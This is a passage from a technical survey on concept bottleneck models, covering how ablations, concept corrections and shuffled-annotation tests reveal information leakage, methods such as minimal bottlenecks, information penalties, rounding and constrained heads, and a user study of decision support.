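Someone could repair the explanation by recording that removing the first feature alone lowers the score by 0.4 and removing the second alone changes nothing. The new account fits both ablations. If the effects add up, removing both features should lower the score by 0.4, but it falls by 3.0. The account has level 5 evidence but fails at level 6, which requires correct predictions for interventions not used to build it.

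Bushnaq and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, met a similar problem in a language model of about 67 million parameters. They split the model's weights into components, trained so that removing any combination of those marked unimportant for a given input should barely change the output. An automated search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

Ablation results also need a comparison, because removing almost anything from a network may disturb it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied whether the reasoning a language model writes out draws on the same features as its direct answers. They applied one sparse autoencoder in both situations and found the features that were active in both. They then subtracted those features' contributions from the activations behind the direct answer, and measured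 the drop in the answer's probability:

Δp = P(ŷ|h) − P(ŷ|h′)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, and h and h′ are the activations before and after the subtraction. Subtracting the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, even when the team matched the overall size of the change. Subtracting the most active features had a slightly larger effect than subtracting the shared ones. The two sets may largely overlap, in which case how strongly the features were active could explain much of the result.

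Overlap between the features poorly predicted their influence. Across five models and four sets of questions, cases with above-median similarity between the two sets of activations were only 1.08 times as likely as average to have an above-median Δp.

The share of variation that a feature explains can be misleading in the same way. In a 2026 report covered by the survey, Gurnee and colleagues divided a concept's activations into a part closely tied to the words a model is likely to produce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

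Ablation cannot test a feature's description, because the predicted and observed drops are the same whatever the feature is called. Setting a feature to zero may also fail the validity condition if the feature is never normally zero.

### Correcting concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the experimenter can set features to their true values instead of zero. The usual procedure is to replace predicted concepts with annotations, one after another, and watch the accuracy on the outcome. If the head uses the features as described, accuracy should rise or hold steady. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score summarises the end of this process:

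S = A_ref − A_model

A_model is the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the true value of every concept, and A_ref is the accuracy of a separate head trained on true values. Comparing them takes into account that a head may be too simple for the task.

Parisini and colleagues argue that a good result does not rule out leakage. They also argue that a poor result always means leakage, which is slightly too strong because the scale of the scores can also cause a poor result. Suppose the outcome is positive only when concepts a and b are both present. The score for a is 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present, while the score for b is 0.4 when it is absent and 0.6 when it is present, so each score shows only whether its concept is present. A head can classify every case correctly by computing 3a + 15b and predicting a positive outcome above 10.5. If a user then replaces b's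 scores with 0 and 1, a case with only b present gets 15, and the head wrongly predicts a positive outcome.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reduces this problem for a model with continuous scores. It sets each corrected concept to the average score of training images with the same annotation, so the head receives values similar in size to those it was trained on.

A good result proves little because correcting every concept takes g out of the calculation. A head trained only on annotations will normally have an intervention score of zero, even if the "yellow belly" unit beneath it responds to the bird's head. The final score therefore tests how f uses the concepts, not what the features detect.

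### Retraining on shuffled annotations

The shuffled-annotation test checks whether accuracy falls to chance when the concept annotations no longer match the images. The experimenter gives each training image another image's annotations, keeps its correct outcome, and retrains the model. Shuffling doesn't change how often each concept or combination of concepts occurs.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applied this test to CIFAR-100, where random guessing is correct 1% of the time. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly, along with the results of correcting concepts in models trained on the original annotations. The label-free model matches its features to CLIP's similarity scores and puts a linear head on those features' continuous values.

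| Model | Shuffled annotations | Original annotations | After 10 corrections | After 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-class | 1.0 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 1.0 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| Label-free | 65.3 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 61.2 |

The label-free model was as accurate with meaningless annotations as with the original ones. A feature trained on shuffled similarities should give every image nearly the same score, but small differences remain, and the model magnifies them when it rescales each feature to a standard spread before passing it to the head. A fourth design, which models correlations between the concepts' raw scores, reached 5.0%, a sign of slight leakage.

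A failed test shows that a design can reach its accuracy without meaningful concepts. It does not prove that the model trained on the original annotations ignores their meaning, but the results of the corrections suggest that it does. On CIFAR-10, 50 corrections lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the yes-or-no bottleneck improved from 86.8% to 89.3%. The "true" values used for the corrections came from CLIP, so some must have been wrong, but bad annotations alone can't explain the decline because the other models improved with the same corrections.

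Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, particularly for a sequentially trained model with yes-or-no concepts. If 30% of images have a concept and the annotations are shuffled, a detector can do no better than output about 0.3 for every image. Rounding turns all these scores into "no", so the later layers receive no information and accuracy falls to chance. This would happen even in a design whose "yellow belly" unit, given real annotations, learns to respond to the bird's head. The test is more demanding for joint training, because training on the prediction error could push information about the outcome into the concepts.

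### Limiting how many features the head may use

If a head stays accurate under a tight limit on the number of features, its accuracy is harder to explain by leakage, because a head usually needs many weights to undo a random mixture of activations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes a common limit on the average number of concepts with nonzero weights per class. A limit of five keeps explanations short, but it also restricts a model with three classes to at most 15 concepts in total. The paper proposes instead counting the concepts that contribute to each decision, without limiting how many the model can use overall.

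*Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested how well such limits work by giving models random concepts for CIFAR-10. Stronger pressure to use few concepts generally lowered the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck. The paper's own design, which restricts the concepts available at each step of a hierarchy, reached 75% accuracy. This was lower than the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy but well above the 10% expected from guessing, so most of the accuracy remained even with meaningless concepts.

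*Clarity* (2026) found that models can be accurate and use few concepts while relying on ones that are incorrect for the image. It therefore scores models on accuracy, sparsity and concept precision together.

### Where the tests disagree

The "striped" feature described earlier, whose exact scores gave away the class, has a CTL of 1, the worst possible, even though its description is correct by the usual standard, with a concept accuracy of 100%. The "yellow belly" feature actually responds to beak length, and its concept accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, but it has no measured task leakage (a CTL of zero). With a linear head, both features pass the agreement test exactly.

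Correction tests and leakage scores can also give conflicting results. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models with more leakage can respond better to corrections. These models have two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the vector that matches the annotation. When training includes such corrections, the network can lower its loss by storing more information about the species in the matching vector. When a user then corrects "yellow belly", part of the improvement in the prediction comes from that extra information. Parisini and colleagues detected this effect on the CUB birds and one artificial data set, but not on three others.

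It therefore makes sense to test a frozen feature with methods that have different weaknesses. Concept accuracy and the conditional leakage measure would both expose the beak-length feature, while CTL would expose the "striped" one. An ablation is still needed to find out whether the later layers use either feature.

### What people do with the concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 participants classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. Each model had a frozen encoder, six yes-or-no concepts, and a linear head trained independently on annotations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers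 for each kind of help participants received.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Predicted class and concepts that users could change | 83 | 83 |

Participants who saw the concepts did better than those who had no model, but their overall advantage over those who saw only the predicted class was not statistically significant in either study. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class.

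Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. When participants changed at least one concept for a sparrow, they classified it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none. There was no such difference for emails.

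About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised accuracy in that group of the sparrow study to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the predicted class. The remaining people may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. In both studies, people who used the controls were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the predicted class.

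The sparrow study used favourable conditions, since the team chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the annotations by hand. Participants could then compare "striped chest" with the bird in the photograph. They could not check in the same way whether a correct concept score also contained information about something else, and the study did not test models with that fault.

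## Ways to make frozen features carry only what their descriptions say

Users can't see extra information in a concept score, so the engineer has to deal with it in the design. Training can change what each feature encodes only before g is frozen. After that, the engineer can limit how much of the extra information reaches the head, limit what the head does with it, or train a new concept layer on the frozen network underneath.

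### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues propose minimal concept bottleneck models, which penalise a feature for containing anything besides its concept. For each photograph, training maximises

log q(y|z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ|zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))

The first term rises as the head gives the true species a higher probability, and the second rises as each feature zⱼ becomes a better predictor of its own concept cⱼ. Together they describe an ordinary, jointly trained concept bottleneck. The third term compares the distribution of the feature's value given the whole photograph, p(zⱼ|x), with its distribution given only the concept's annotation, q(zⱼ|cⱼ). If the two are identical, someone who knows the annotation learns nothing more about the feature's value from the photograph. The weights β and γ balance the three terms.

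The average of this divergence over photographs is at least I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information the feature contains about the photograph beyond its concept. Reducing the divergence to zero therefore removes all of this extra information.

For a yes-or-no concept, the network computes a score and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the divergence is half the squared distance between the score and its target. In the earlier "striped" example, the two classes' probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20 correspond to scores of about −2.2 and −1.4. With a target of −3, the penalties are 0.8²/2 = 0.32 and 1.6²/2 = 1.28. Both can be zero only if the two classes have the same score, which the usual concept loss does not require.

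The noise matters too, because if the scores for the two classes are −3.00 and −2.99, noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides almost all of the difference. An engineer who froze this network, switched off the noise and trained a new head would lose that protection, because the head could magnify the difference with a large weight. If the features will be frozen anyway, the engineer could also drop the first term, so that errors in predicting the species never affect g.

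Almudévar and colleagues tested the method with deliberately incomplete concepts. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two collections of images of simple objects, the outcome was the object's shape. For the birds, they kept the concepts from 12 of 27 attribute groups, and for the animals (AwA2), 20 of 85 concepts. They measured leakage as the percentage of the uncertainty about omitted properties that the features remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with minimal ones that have a weak or a strong penalty, and all its figures are percentages.

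| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, weak penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

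On Shapes3D the concepts were the object's colour and size, which carry almost no information about its shape, so nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy above 30% must have come from leakage. The model with a weak penalty must also have leaked the shape, since it still predicted the shape correctly every time. Its measured leakage was only 2.5% because the measure covered the colours of the floor and walls but not the object's shape.

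The method worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed only about a twentieth of the measured leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is hard when images vary a lot. The accuracy of the concept predictions fell by at most half a percentage point on the three photographic data sets.

Ordinary features also kept information that was useless for predicting the outcome. On Shapes3D, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, while the minimal features removed none. This matters for frozen features because someone may later train a new head on them to predict an outcome that does depend on orientation.

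To correct a concept in a minimal model, the user sets the feature to 3 or −3, the values used as its targets in training. On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, the models with weak and medium penalties responded best to corrections, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected. The ordinary model sometimes made more errors after several corrections. On the animal dataset, where all the models leaked little, corrections helped all of them about equally.

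An engineer has to choose γ without knowing the leakage, because the omitted properties have no annotations. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the older impurity score instead, which measures how well one concept's feature predicts another concept. Its rank correlation with the measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 across their five data sets.

### Two other penalties

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that the concept layer contains about the image. With Z for that layer, one version of their loss is

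L_Y + L_C + β I(X;Z)

The other version replaces the last term with an approximation based on the entropy of the concepts. Because the network computes Z from the photograph alone, the penalised quantity has two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C)

Suppose a "yellow belly" feature contains one bit of information about belly colour and half a bit about head shape. The minimal model's penalty applies only to the half bit about head shape, while Galliamov and colleagues' penalty applies to all 1.5 bits, so the concept loss has to preserve the information about belly colour.

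They added the penalty to several existing designs and tested them on the birds, the animals and aPY, which contains photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy on the birds rose for every design, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained model with graded scores. On aPY, the same design improved from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network. Accuracy on the animals changed by between −1.3 and +0.3 percentage points.

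With the penalty, the jointly trained bird model's impurity score fell from 4.69 to 2.00, where lower is better. For an independently trained model with yes-or-no concepts, it fell only from 3.77 to 3.58, less than the variation between runs. The penalty may therefore add little when the training order already keeps species errors from reaching g. It also helped less than a fuller list of concepts. After the team removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the joint model scored 13.23 with the penalty, much worse than its 4.69 with all the concepts and no penalty.

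With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the team corrected more groups of concepts, while the ordinary joint model's accuracy dipped partway through. It is less clear why the penalty works. It should reduce the information about the image in the concept layer, but in some cases the ordinary models' concept layers contained less than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary models discard useful information and keep the wrong kind. They also tried six values of β and found no clear pattern.

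Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the concepts-task leakage score into a loss:

L_leak = ([I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))²

Squaring the difference also penalises a feature that carries less information about the outcome than its concept does. Researchers usually estimate these quantities by sorting scores into bins, but a small change to a score often leaves it in the same bin and the estimate unchanged, so training gets no gradient. Moreau and colleagues instead place a smooth bell curve over each score. They increase the weight of the loss gradually so that the network can learn the concepts first.

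They tested the loss on two text datasets (AG News and DBpedia), on news articles with pictures (N24News), and on 15 of the bird species with written descriptions. The table compares their model with an independently trained one, both built on the smaller of two CLIP networks.

| Data set | Accuracy (%), independent | Accuracy (%), leakage loss | Leakage, independent | Leakage, leakage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
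| AG News | 86.6 | 90.6 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 97.3 | 99.2 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| N24News | 97.3 | 97.7 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Birds | 66.2 | 79.3 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

With the larger CLIP network, the independent model leaked less on the birds than Moreau and colleagues' model, at 0.025 against 0.045. Low leakage scores for their model are also weak evidence, because it was trained directly on a version of the score. Measuring accuracy as concepts are corrected is a test less tied to that training. On N24News, theirs was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as they corrected more concepts. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and got slightly worse.

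This loss, like the score it is based on, is zero for the "yellow belly" feature that responds to beak length, so only the concept loss pushes that feature to respond to the belly. The minimal model's penalty would apply, because the feature varies among birds with the same belly colour. But all three methods rely on the annotations. If every bird of a species is given the same annotations, a feature that identifies the species from the head can match them perfectly and incur no penalty from the minimal model.

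### Rounding the scores

Once g is frozen, the simplest remedy is to convert each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. In the "striped" example, 0.10 and 0.20 both become 0, so the head can no longer separate the classes. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposed models built on such yes-or-no concepts, often called hard concepts.

Rounding also removes legitimate information about how certain a prediction is. Suppose one species has a yellow belly and a long beak, another has a white belly and a short beak, and the two are equally common. For one photograph, the frozen network gives a probability of 0.55 for a yellow belly and 0.05 for a long beak. If the probabilities are accurate and the errors are independent, the odds in favour of the first species are

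(0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.06

so the bird belongs to the second species with a probability of about 94%. After rounding, the belly indicates one species and the beak the other, and the head has no reason to prefer either.

How much rounding the scores to zero or one reduces accuracy depends on the rest of the design. In Galliamov and colleagues' unpenalised bird models, joint training reached 70.8% with graded scores and 65.0% with rounded ones. With independent training, the rounded version was slightly better, at 64.4% against 63.9%. This may be because a head trained only on zeros and ones gains little from the values in between.

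As Makonnen and colleagues describe, Havasi and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a side channel for information the concepts lack and by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. If "yellow belly" is present, for instance, "yellow throat" becomes more likely. Modelling such dependencies need not cause leakage. The latent-class model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also includes them, yet its accuracy fell to chance when the annotations were shuffled.

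*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tries to keep graded scores by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different units randomly switched off and combines the results. The paper reports that the resulting scores contain no leaked information. This result would need checking on each new network, because the combined score could still differ slightly between classes.

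Rounding limits each feature to one bit of information, which is a tight limit only if there are few features. Three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most eight classes, but 112 can carry up to 112 bits, far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that information can still leak through hard concepts that are irrelevant to the outcome, which fits what Mahinpei and colleagues found with random concepts.

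Rounding also doesn't correct a wrong description. If the "yellow belly" feature responds to beak length, its rounded value still carries information about beak length.

### Constraining the head

Independent training, in which the head learns only from true annotations, keeps it from learning to use leaked information. Makonnen and colleagues note that Margeloiu and colleagues recommended combining this with hard concepts. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the lack of communication between g and the head during training. If g is already frozen, there is no such communication to lose. The only remaining source of loss is the mismatch between training and testing, which did not reduce accuracy on the bird data in Koh and colleagues' study.

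Restricting the head limits how it can combine the extra information in many features. Tapli and colleagues train the head with the penalty

λ‖W‖₁ + (1 − λ)‖W‖²

where the first part pushes small weights to zero and the second discourages large ones. The second part is useful against leakage because magnifying a small difference takes a large weight, such as the 20 in the earlier "striped" head. However, they also train the head to imitate a classifier that reads all of the image network's activations. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27% to 85.47%, but it could also encourage the head to use leaked information.

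Zhang and colleagues go further and remove the adjustable weights. Their head stores one list of zeros and ones per class, recording which concepts a typical member should have. It chooses the class with the smallest distance

d = Σₖ |zₖ − pₖ|

where pₖ is the class's entry for concept k. If yellow warblers should have a yellow belly but no red wing, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a distance of 0.2. With "striped" as the only feature, 0.10 and 0.20 are both closer to 0 than to 1, so this head cannot separate the two classes. With many features, small differences can still decide a close case.

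On frozen concept scores, this head was slightly less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier: 76.01% against 76.46% on birds, 64.81% against 66.33% on skin lesions, and 98.96% against 99.17% on everyday objects. But it tolerated random errors in the concept scores better. The benefit in the "striped" example follows from the design, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested it because they did not measure leakage.

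A small selection of concepts can also be enough. *AnyBottle* had competitive accuracy and needed fewer concepts than four annotation-free methods on every data set except one of skin images, where it needed a larger selection.

A simple head can cause leakage if g is still training. Suppose the outcome is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear head that receives the true values can get at most 75% right. Joint training can get around this limit by changing the scores:

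| Concepts present | Scores | Sum | Sum after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 and 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a head that predicts a positive outcome above 1.3 is always right. After a user corrects the concepts, the head is right only when neither concept is present, and its accuracy drops to 25%. If g had been frozen first, nothing would have pushed its scores into this pattern, and the simple head would only have been less accurate.

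Moreau and colleagues found evidence of this effect in their jointly trained news model. They replaced the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept's contribution to each class. Leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and the error in the concept scores halved, while accuracy hardly changed. The new head still adds up separate contributions, so, like the linear head, it could not solve the two-concept example from true values.

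### Replacing the concept layer

If the description is wrong, the engineer can keep the image network frozen and train a new concept layer on better annotations. The annotated images should be similar to the task's images, because covariate shift can make the learned concepts unreliable even when the annotations are correct, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with abstract patterns.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* applies this remedy to sparse autoencoders. It treats each autoencoder feature's name as a hypothesis and collects about 1,000 annotated images for it, some with the named concept and some without. A new concept layer is trained on these images, with unannotated image-concept pairs marked as missing. Each new unit learns to match the name, even if the original feature responded to something else. The description can still be wrong if the annotations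 contain systematic errors, and the unit's scores can still leak information beyond the named concept, so rounding the scores or restricting the head may also be necessary.

### When less leakage costs accuracy

Almudévar and colleagues argue that removing leakage must lower accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, while Galliamov and colleagues report that their penalty usually raises it. Much of the disagreement comes from the concepts each team used. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld concepts, and on MPI3D and Shapes3D the remaining ones were nearly useless for predicting the outcome. Galliamov and colleagues measured accuracy with the full lists. Moreau and colleagues used 195 concepts that a language model wrote to separate four news categories. Adding the leakage loss cut leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

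The teams also measured different things. Galliamov and colleagues used an impurity score that covers information about other concepts, not about the outcome. Their objective also rewards the concept layer for being informative about the outcome, whether or not that information belongs to the concepts. So their models could have become more accurate partly through task leakage that the score does not measure.

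Even when the list of concepts is sufficient, g may predict the concepts badly, as in Marcou and colleagues' experiment with 22 bird concepts. If leaked information was making up for those errors, a penalty that removes it will lower accuracy until the concept predictions improve.

When the list of concepts is incomplete, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate unit for whatever the concepts omit, so that the described features can carry only what their descriptions say. They leave testing this to future work. The extra unit would be a side channel, and the approach resembles the benign leakage that Espinosa Zarlenga defends.
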